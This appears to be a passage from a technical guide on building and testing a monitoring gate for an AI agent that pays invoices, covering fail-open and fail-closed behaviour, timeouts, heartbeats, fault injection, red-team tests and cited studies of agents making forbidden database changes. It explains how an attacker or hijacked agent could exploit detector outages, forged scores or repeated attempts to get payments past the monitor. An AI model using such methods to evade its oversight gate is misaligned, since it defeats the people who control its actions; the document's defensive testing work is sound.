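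Scores for single actions need a different rule, because each is evidence about a different action. If action 41 scores 0.9 and action 43 scores 0.2, the 0.2 doesn't make action 41 any safer. The gate should record both scores and respond to the 0.9 whenever it arrives. If the scores for actions 41 and 43 arrive but the score for action 42 doesn't, the gate should treat action 42 as unscored.

A score can also arrive after the gate has stopped waiting. If the gate is still holding the payment, it can use the late score as long as the message passes all the usual checks. If the agent has cancelled the payment and submitted it again, the new request has a new identifier and needs its own score. If the payment has already gone out, a high score should trigger an immediate alert to a person, because the bank may still be able to recall the money.

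### When no score arrives

Suppose the detector is available 99.9% of the time, and a company's agents make 100,000 evenly spread calls a day. The detector is unavailable for about 86 seconds a day, which affects about 100 calls. A gate that fails open lets all 100 go ahead unscored, while one that fails closed stops all 100, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

When outages are random, failing open lets few harmful calls through unscored. If 10 of the 100,000 daily calls are harmful, this would happen about once every 100 days, while a detector that catches 90% of harmful calls already misses one a day. The risk is higher if an attacker can cause the outage, because the attacker then chooses which calls go unscored, and all of them could be harmful.

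NVD's *CVE-2024-23324* (2024), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a fault in the Envoy proxy that allowed a client to make the authorisation check fail. If the operator had set the proxy to fail open, it would then let the request through. The forger may be able to do something similar to the invoice detector by sending an attachment that takes too long to process, a malformed file that crashes it, or hundreds of small invoices that fill its queue.

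Downtime also tends to come in continuous stretches. 99.9% availability allows a single outage of almost nine hours each year, during which about 36,500 of the calls would arrive. An attacker could notice and exploit an outage that long.

A gate can also switch to a reduced mode, in which the agent may take only reversible actions. The invoice agent could still read e-mails, look up suppliers and prepare payments, but the gate would hold the payments until the detector was working again.

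| | Fail open | Fail closed | Reduced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do during an outage | Anything the hard rules permit | Nothing | Reversible actions |
| The forged $50,000 payment | Goes out unless a hard rule stops it | Waits | Waits |
| An honest bill | Paid on time | Late | Late, but ready to send |
| What an attacker gains from an outage | Unscored payments | A halt to all the agent's work | A halt to payments and other irreversible actions |

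Reduced mode disrupts the invoice company very little. The company makes 320 payments in 90 days, so a nine-hour outage would usually delay one or two. It would be more disruptive for a company whose agent answers customers all day. That company might let some irreversible actions continue under a hard limit, such as refunds of up to $20 each and $500 in total.

Reversible actions can still prepare an attack. During an outage, a hijacked agent might save a note that describes an attacker's account as verified, then rely on that note once payments resume. Before the gate leaves reduced mode, the detector should score the actions it missed.

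ClawSentry has a similar rule for its language-model review. If that review fails, the decision from the fixed rules stands, and an action that needed a closer look doesn't go ahead without a valid clearance. Clear-cut cases continue, so one failed component doesn't stop all work.

### The settings in Kubernetes, Envoy and XACML

Kubernetes and Envoy both fail closed by default, but their wait times differ greatly. The Kubernetes settings come from the version 1.35 edition of Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

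| | Kubernetes admission webhooks | Envoy external authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Default wait | 10 seconds | 200 milliseconds for a service called over gRPC, a common protocol between programs |
| Permitted wait | 1 to 30 seconds | Set by the operator |
| Default response to a failure | Reject the request (failurePolicy: Fail) | Deny the request (failure_mode_allow: false) |
| Setting that makes it fail open | failurePolicy: Ignore | failure_mode_allow: true |

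A detector that needs four seconds would fit within Kubernetes' default timeout, but every request would time out under Envoy's. An operator who saw every request fail might then set Envoy to fail open, which would let each request through before its score arrived. The operator should lengthen the timeout instead. Neither system can keep a connection open while a clerk phones a supplier about a payment, so the gate has to store the payment and tell the agent that it is delayed.

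Products built on these systems may have other defaults. KEDA is an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs. Its *Admission Webhooks*, written for version 2.13, states that its webhooks use Ignore by default, so they don't block a change when the service that checks it is unavailable, unless the operator changes the setting to Fail. A buyer should therefore check the setting in the installed product.

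Failing open can be reasonable for a component that isn't the final check. Kubernetes recommends it for webhooks that modify requests, as long as a validating check then examines the result. In the invoice system, the program that adds "account not in supplier file" to a tool call could fail open if the gate held any payment without that information.

XACML, the access-policy standard, defines three kinds of enforcement point. All three allow an action after a Permit and block it after a Deny. They differ when the result is Indeterminate, meaning the decision point could not reach an answer, or NotApplicable, meaning no policy covered the request. In both cases, a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the action and a permit-biased one allows it. The standard does not define what a base enforcement point does in these cases.

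A permit-biased enforcement point could also release a payment that the policy denies. If the Deny comes with an obligation, such as opening a case for the accounts department, then according to OASIS the enforcement point denies the request only if it can carry out that obligation. If the case system is down, the wording appears to let the payment through. A deny-biased enforcement point would refuse it, so that kind is the better choice for payments.

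### Silence is not a low score

A deny-biased gate can still let a payment through because its score is missing. Suppose the gate's policy generally permits payments but has a rule that denies those with a score of at least 0.5. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty set of values, and a comparison with an empty set is false. The rule then doesn't apply, so the decision point returns Permit. Setting MustBePresent to true for the score prevents this by making the result Indeterminate when the score is missing. Gates written in other languages need an equivalent test, including for new sessions that have no score yet.

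With synchronous scoring, the gate treats a score as missing when its timer runs out. With the other two timings, the gate needs a heartbeat to distinguish a detector that is running but not sending scores from one that has stopped. A heartbeat is a short message that the detector sends at regular intervals. If the detector sends one every five seconds and the gate switches to reduced mode after 15 seconds without one, an agent that acts once a second can take about 15 actions before the gate responds. A limit of ten unscored actions would stop the agent sooner.

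A detector can keep sending heartbeats while its scoring function is stuck, so each heartbeat should include the number of the last action scored, the length of the queue and the state of each data source. It also needs a signature and a serial number, so that an attacker who has stopped the detector can't replay old heartbeats.

The timeout should depend on how long the action can wait. A payment can usually wait several minutes, so a timeout of 60 seconds causes little harm and prevents many needless holds. When one service calls another, each may have its own timeout. SUSE notes that a request to its policy server for Kubernetes has two, one in Kubernetes and one in the policy server. The called service's timeout should be shorter. If the gate waits 10 seconds and the detector stops after 8, the detector still has time to report why it has no score. If the detector runs for 30 seconds,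 the last 20 are wasted because the gate has already stopped waiting.

The detector's queue needs a limit. A detector that completes one score a second can finish only ten within a 10-second timeout. An eleventh request would time out, so the detector should reject it immediately and let the gate treat the action as unscored. Payments should have a separate queue with its own share of the detector's capacity. Otherwise, a forger could delay payment scores by making the agent open hundreds of e-mails.

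The gate should also count refusals made because the detector didn't answer separately from refusals based on a score. Kubernetes labels the two differently in its rejection counter, and Envoy keeps separate counts of errors, denials and requests allowed because of a failure. If the invoice gate recorded every held payment as "suspicious", the company might adjust its thresholds when it needed to restart the detector.

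The company must be able to restart the detector when the detector isn't working. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a webhook, which checks requests, can block the creation of its own replacement and so stay down. Similarly, if the company uses another agent to maintain its servers, and the gate holds that agent's commands until they have scores, the agent can't restart the detector. A person needs a separate way to restart it. The company also needs a separate way to make urgent payments. In one example in the Kubernetes documentation, users with a special "breakglass" permission can skip a webhook that otherwise fails closed. For payments, the company could require two people to approve each use of such a permission, and it should never give the permission to the agent.

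## Testing the arrangement and keeping it working

The invoice company has to test its gate with an action the gate should refuse, both before relying on it and after every change. Without this test, the company cannot tell whether a gate that has refused nothing is broken or has had nothing to refuse.

### A payment the gate must refuse

In the first test, the agent uses the normal payment tool to propose a small payment, say $1, to an account that the company owns but has left off the payee list. The tester then checks that the gate's log contains a refusal under the payee rule and that the bank's record contains no payment.

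The tester should check both the gate's log and the bank's record. The gate can log a refusal while the same payment goes out by another route, and a payment may be missing from the bank's record only because the bank connection was down. To rule that out, the tester should send a legitimate $1 payment to a listed account immediately after the test payment. If only the legitimate payment appears in the bank's record, the connection and the tester's search both work, and the gate distinguished between the two payments.

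An empty search result is easy to mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in which parts of one personal-assistant agent failed without raising a useful alarm. In the longest, a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools' access, and their empty output was recorded as normal. In another incident, 67 automatic checks had run an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this only when a deliberate violation did not set off a new check.

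For each hard rule, the company should send a test payment that breaks it. It should also send one payment that breaks no rule but should score high enough to be held. The company should also try to reach the bank through the shell and other routes, since Toyoda and colleagues found that a control can check one route and miss another. The invoice agent passes if no forbidden payment reaches the bank, each refusal or hold has the right reason, and the honest payment arrives.

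### Observation mode

In observation mode, the detector scores real payments and the gate records its decisions without enforcing them. A clerk still has to approve the payments as before, because the new system doesn't protect the money yet.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this feature for the company's agent gateway. One counter shows how many requests a trial rule matched, and a second shows how many decisions the rule would have changed. The second is more useful, because a trial rule may match only requests that another rule already refuses. AWS advises that if the second counter stays at zero, switching the rule on will not block current traffic. But the counter may also stay at zero because the rule is faulty, so the tester still needs to try a forged invoice that the rule should catch. A third counter counts incomplete evaluations, which can leave entries out of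 the results.

AWS recommends choosing a threshold after collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic. If nobody has labelled the cases, people can classify a sample of those with high, middle and low scores. Over 90 days, the invoice company's clerks could check the ten or so first payments to new accounts and perhaps 30 of the other 310 payments. The invoice agent passes if every payment has a valid score, the clerks could handle all the holds, and the gate would have held every forged invoice the tester planted.

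Observation mode can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested rules that refuse forbidden changes to an airline's bookings. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The company should therefore begin enforcement with a few suppliers.

AWS also uses the name LOG_ONLY for two settings, one for a single rule and one for the whole policy engine. If the engine is in LOG_ONLY, even rules marked ACTIVE block nothing. Somebody who activated the rule but forgot to change the engine's setting would have a gate that logs actions without blocking them. Repeating the $1 test would reveal the mistake.

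### Breaking each link

The next step is fault injection, or causing faults on purpose. Each fault should affect an honest payment that the gate would otherwise allow. The gate would hold the forged $50,000 invoice anyway, so that hold would not show whether the fault had any effect.

| Fault | How to cause it | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stopped | Stop its process just before a payment | The gate holds the payment, records that it has no score and alerts a person |
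| Detector delayed | Delay the reply beyond the gate's timeout | The gate holds the payment when the timeout ends |
| Forged score | Send a score of 0.05 signed with the wrong key | The gate rejects the message and raises a security alert |
| Expired score | Deliver a genuine message after its expiry time | The gate rejects the message and asks for a new score |
| Duplicate score | Send the same message again with a second, identical payment | The first payment goes out once, and the second waits for its own score |
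| Empty reply | Return a success code with no score | The gate treats the payment as unscored, not as scored 0 |

The empty reply comes from *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), which replaced tools' results with empty or incomplete ones that still reported success. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) delayed replies by about 15 seconds. If the payment timeout is 60 seconds, a delay of that length should change nothing, but a 90-second delay should produce a hold. That study also made a guardrail record a pass for a request that violated the policy, and predicted that this fault would be among the hardest to diagnose. It logged every injected fault separately, and the company should do the same so that it can compare its alerts with the faults that occurred.

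The tester should also confirm that the alert reaches someone, including at night. In one of Wu's incidents, a gateway was down for nine hours while three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, a second program logged a warning but didn't send it, and a restart script reported success without checking. After each repair, the held payments should go out exactly once.

Passing the tests on this list is weak evidence that the payment gate will handle other faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a guard against tools that return wrong data without an error. On the fault types it was built for, the guard let the agent answer 80% of tasks with a 3.9% risk of error, but it released wrong answers marked as verified when the fault types were new. Someone who didn't build the payment gate should therefore choose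 some of the test faults.

### An attacker who knows the design

An attacker can look for a weak case that a fixed list of tests misses, so the company should have a separate team attack a copy of the system connected to a simulated bank. The team should get the rules, the thresholds and a description of what the detector reads, but not the keys or passwords. It has a fixed number of attempts to move money to a test account and can change its approach after each refusal.

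An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 46%. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends running each case several times and reporting the worst outcome. ClawSentry's published tests didn't include an attacker who tries repeatedly.

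If the company has a strict payee list, a pass means no money reaches the test account. If its agent may pay new accounts, some money may get through. A pass then means the total stays within the company's limit for new accounts, even when the team has obtained a low score. The repeated refusals must also bring in a person before the attempts run out.

### Measuring the whole arrangement

A detector's benchmark accuracy measures only one part of the protection. Suppose the invoice detector flags 90% of forged invoices, 95% of forged payments are routed through the gate, and clerks recognise 80% of the forgeries they review. The arrangement then stops 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 68% of forgeries, so about a third get paid, rather than just the tenth that the detector misses. This calculation assumes the three failures are independent, but a forger who found a route around the gate would use it every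 time. Hard rules can make the arrangement perform better than the detector alone, because they stop some forged payments that the detector scores low.

Four measures describe the whole:

| Measure | Definition | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions completed | Harmful actions that took effect, divided by those attempted | 3 of 100 forged invoices paid: 3% |
| Legitimate tasks lost | Share of honest tasks completed without the arrangement, minus the share completed with it | 98% without, 95% with: 3 percentage points |
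| Time to containment | Time from the first signal until no further harmful action can take effect | High score at 10:20, last route closed at 10:21: 1 minute |
| Actions scored | Actions with a valid score before the gate decided, divided by all actions | 312 of 320 payments: 97.5% |

The first two measures should be considered together, because a gate that refused everything would block all harmful actions but also all useful work. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo records for each run whether the injected task succeeded and whether the user's task succeeded. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study whose monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

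For the last measure, the company should take the total from the bank's record and add the payments that the gate refused. The gate's log would give an incomplete total because it omits payments that bypassed the gate.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun measure containment time from the start of the incident. If the forged e-mail in the example arrived at 10:00, containment took 21 minutes by that definition. The company should record both times, since the one-minute figure leaves out detection time. If a scheduled payment is still waiting at the bank, the incident is not yet contained, even if the agent is paused.

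Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running drills with a harmless incident, such as an endless loop, and reporting the slowest results as well as the median. Suppose nine drills take 20 seconds each, but a tenth, on a Sunday night, takes 40 minutes because nobody answers the alert. The median is still 20 seconds, so it doesn't reveal the delay that an attacker could exploit by choosing a Sunday night.

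### The tau2-bench study

Testing also requires a method for deciding which actions were harmful, and different methods can give very different answers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four methods on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. The agent can change a database, and a written policy limits the changes it may make. Im ran 90 tasks three times with each combination of two models and four gate settings, for 2,160 episodes.

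Native scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answers. A language-model judge read the conversation and tool calls, and a second version of the judge also received the policy. The "boundary evaluator", a simple program, compared whether a task required a database change with whether one occurred. Two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing these verdicts.

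When the judge assessed an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of the labelled episodes, and the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered entirely correct. A company that used such judges to grade its refusal tests could therefore get a consistent but wrong result, so the tester should check the bank's record.

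The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden changes, largely because Im defined these as changes made in tasks that required none. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the people judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong. Of these, the boundary evaluator caught 24, Sol without the policy caught 34, and native scoring caught 40.

Most of the boundary evaluator's misses were required changes with the wrong content or timing. This would be a serious gap for the invoice agent. If the company owed the supplier money, a payment would be required, so the evaluator would pass one even if it went to the forger's account. The tester also has to compare the account and the amount.

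Im's gates used a language model to check each change before the agent made it. The mildest setting only recorded a failed check. The next setting let the agent retry up to twice, then allowed its last version. Only the strictest setting could block the change and end the episode.

Without gates, 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) contained a forbidden change. With the strictest setting, 54 of 540 did, a figure inferred from Im's paired counts. Im made eight comparisons between these two settings, and none showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. In the retail tasks with GPT-4.1, 17 episodes that succeeded without gates failed with them, as measured by the boundary evaluator, and four changed from failure to success.

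Judging by the records, one reason may be that the checking model received only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or of the last eight if that digest was too long. In one episode, the status of an order began at character 950 of a tool result, so the model never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times. In another, the digest left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Truncation was more common in the retail tasks, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, than in the airline tasks, where 27.5% did. Im didn't repair the digest and repeat the test, so nobody knows how much of the result this fault explains.

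The study is good evidence that a gate can run as designed and still provide no measurable protection, but weak evidence against gates in general. The strictest setting ended only 15 episodes, and the results don't rule out a moderate benefit. All the models came from OpenAI, and Im and a colleague labelled the episodes themselves.

Reddy and colleagues got a better result on the same benchmark's airline tasks by using fixed rules that read the database directly. With GPT-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave almost the same increase. They measured completed tasks rather than forbidden changes, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They also wrote and tested the rules on the same set of tasks.

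In their audit of individual rules, a rule about cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals, but a rule about baggage was right in only 2 of 42. The overall improvement hid the baggage rule's errors, so the invoice company should count correct and incorrect refusals for each rule and save the exact input that the detector received for each payment.

The measured improvement also depends on the choice of test cases. On eight tasks selected because they contained many of the targeted failures, success rose by 30 percentage points instead of 12.4.

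### How much a perfect result proves

If the gate stops all 100 forged invoices in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a miss rate of p, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

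| Trials without a miss | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one miss in 100 trials, the limit rises to 4.7%. If each forged invoice is for $50,000, a 3% miss rate means an average loss of $1,500 per attempt.

The trials must also be different enough to count separately. A hundred copies of one forged invoice with slightly different amounts provide little more evidence than a single copy. Im's 2,160 episodes came from only 90 tasks, so the statistical tests treated each task as a unit. The limit applies only to forgeries like those in the test, so a forger with a new method may succeed every time. A year without a known fraud adds little evidence, because there may have been no attempts.

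### Changes after the launch

A new detector version can change which payments the gate holds, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose version 2.4 of the invoice detector divides the total surprise by 12 instead of 10. The forged $50,000 invoice still scores 0.73, so the gate holds it. But a new account alone now contributes 0.42 instead of 0.50, so a forged bill for an ordinary amount could score below the 0.5 threshold. A sudden change in the share of payments held on the day of the upgrade is a sign of this problem. The company can find it earlier by running old payments and test forgeries through both versions and listing every decision that differs. Until somebody approves a threshold for the new version, the gate should treat that version's scores as missing.

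Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest rejecting a new version if the share of test scenarios with an unsafe action rises by more than 2 percentage points for any type of attack. If both versions have a true rate of 5% and each is tested in 100 independent trials, a rise that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in five. A company that uses such a narrow limit needs more trials.

Careless approvals can also distort the baseline, so only payments that somebody has confirmed should enter it. Ten of the last 320 payments went to new accounts, which gave a new account a value of 5.00 in the invoice detector's calculation. If careless approvals raise that number to 40, or 1 in 8, the value falls to 3.00, and a new account adds 0.30 to the score instead of 0.50. The company can detect this by scoring the same forged invoice every month against the same 12 supplier bills. In this example,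 the invoice's score would fall from 0.87 to 0.67 even though the detector's version had not changed.

When reviewers tire, they work faster, approve almost everything, and make fewer calls to suppliers, which the telephone log will show. The company can also test the clerks by putting one forged invoice a month in their queue, with the gate set to discard it whatever they decide. A single miss is a useful warning, but even if the clerks catch all 12 forgeries in a year, their miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

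Emergency exceptions can stay in place after the emergency ends. For example, somebody might let payments under $10,000 go out without a score while the detector is down, then forget to remove the exception. Each exception needs an owner and an end time that the gate enforces. The gate should also record which payments use the exception, so the company can see whether any still do after the detector recovers. A rule in observation mode can also be a forgotten exception, so the company should look for rules in that mode that have no test in progress.

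Automated checks will miss some of these problems. One of Wu's monitoring programs stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. People reading the agent's output found about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests mostly kept passing. Wu studied only one system and selected failures that the tests had missed, so the figure understates how much such tests catch.

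Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of each of 13 similar failures. The invoice company should therefore turn every incident into a permanent test. Someone should also compare the bank's record with suppliers' statements each month, because a supplier whose money went to a forger will still list the invoice as unpaid.
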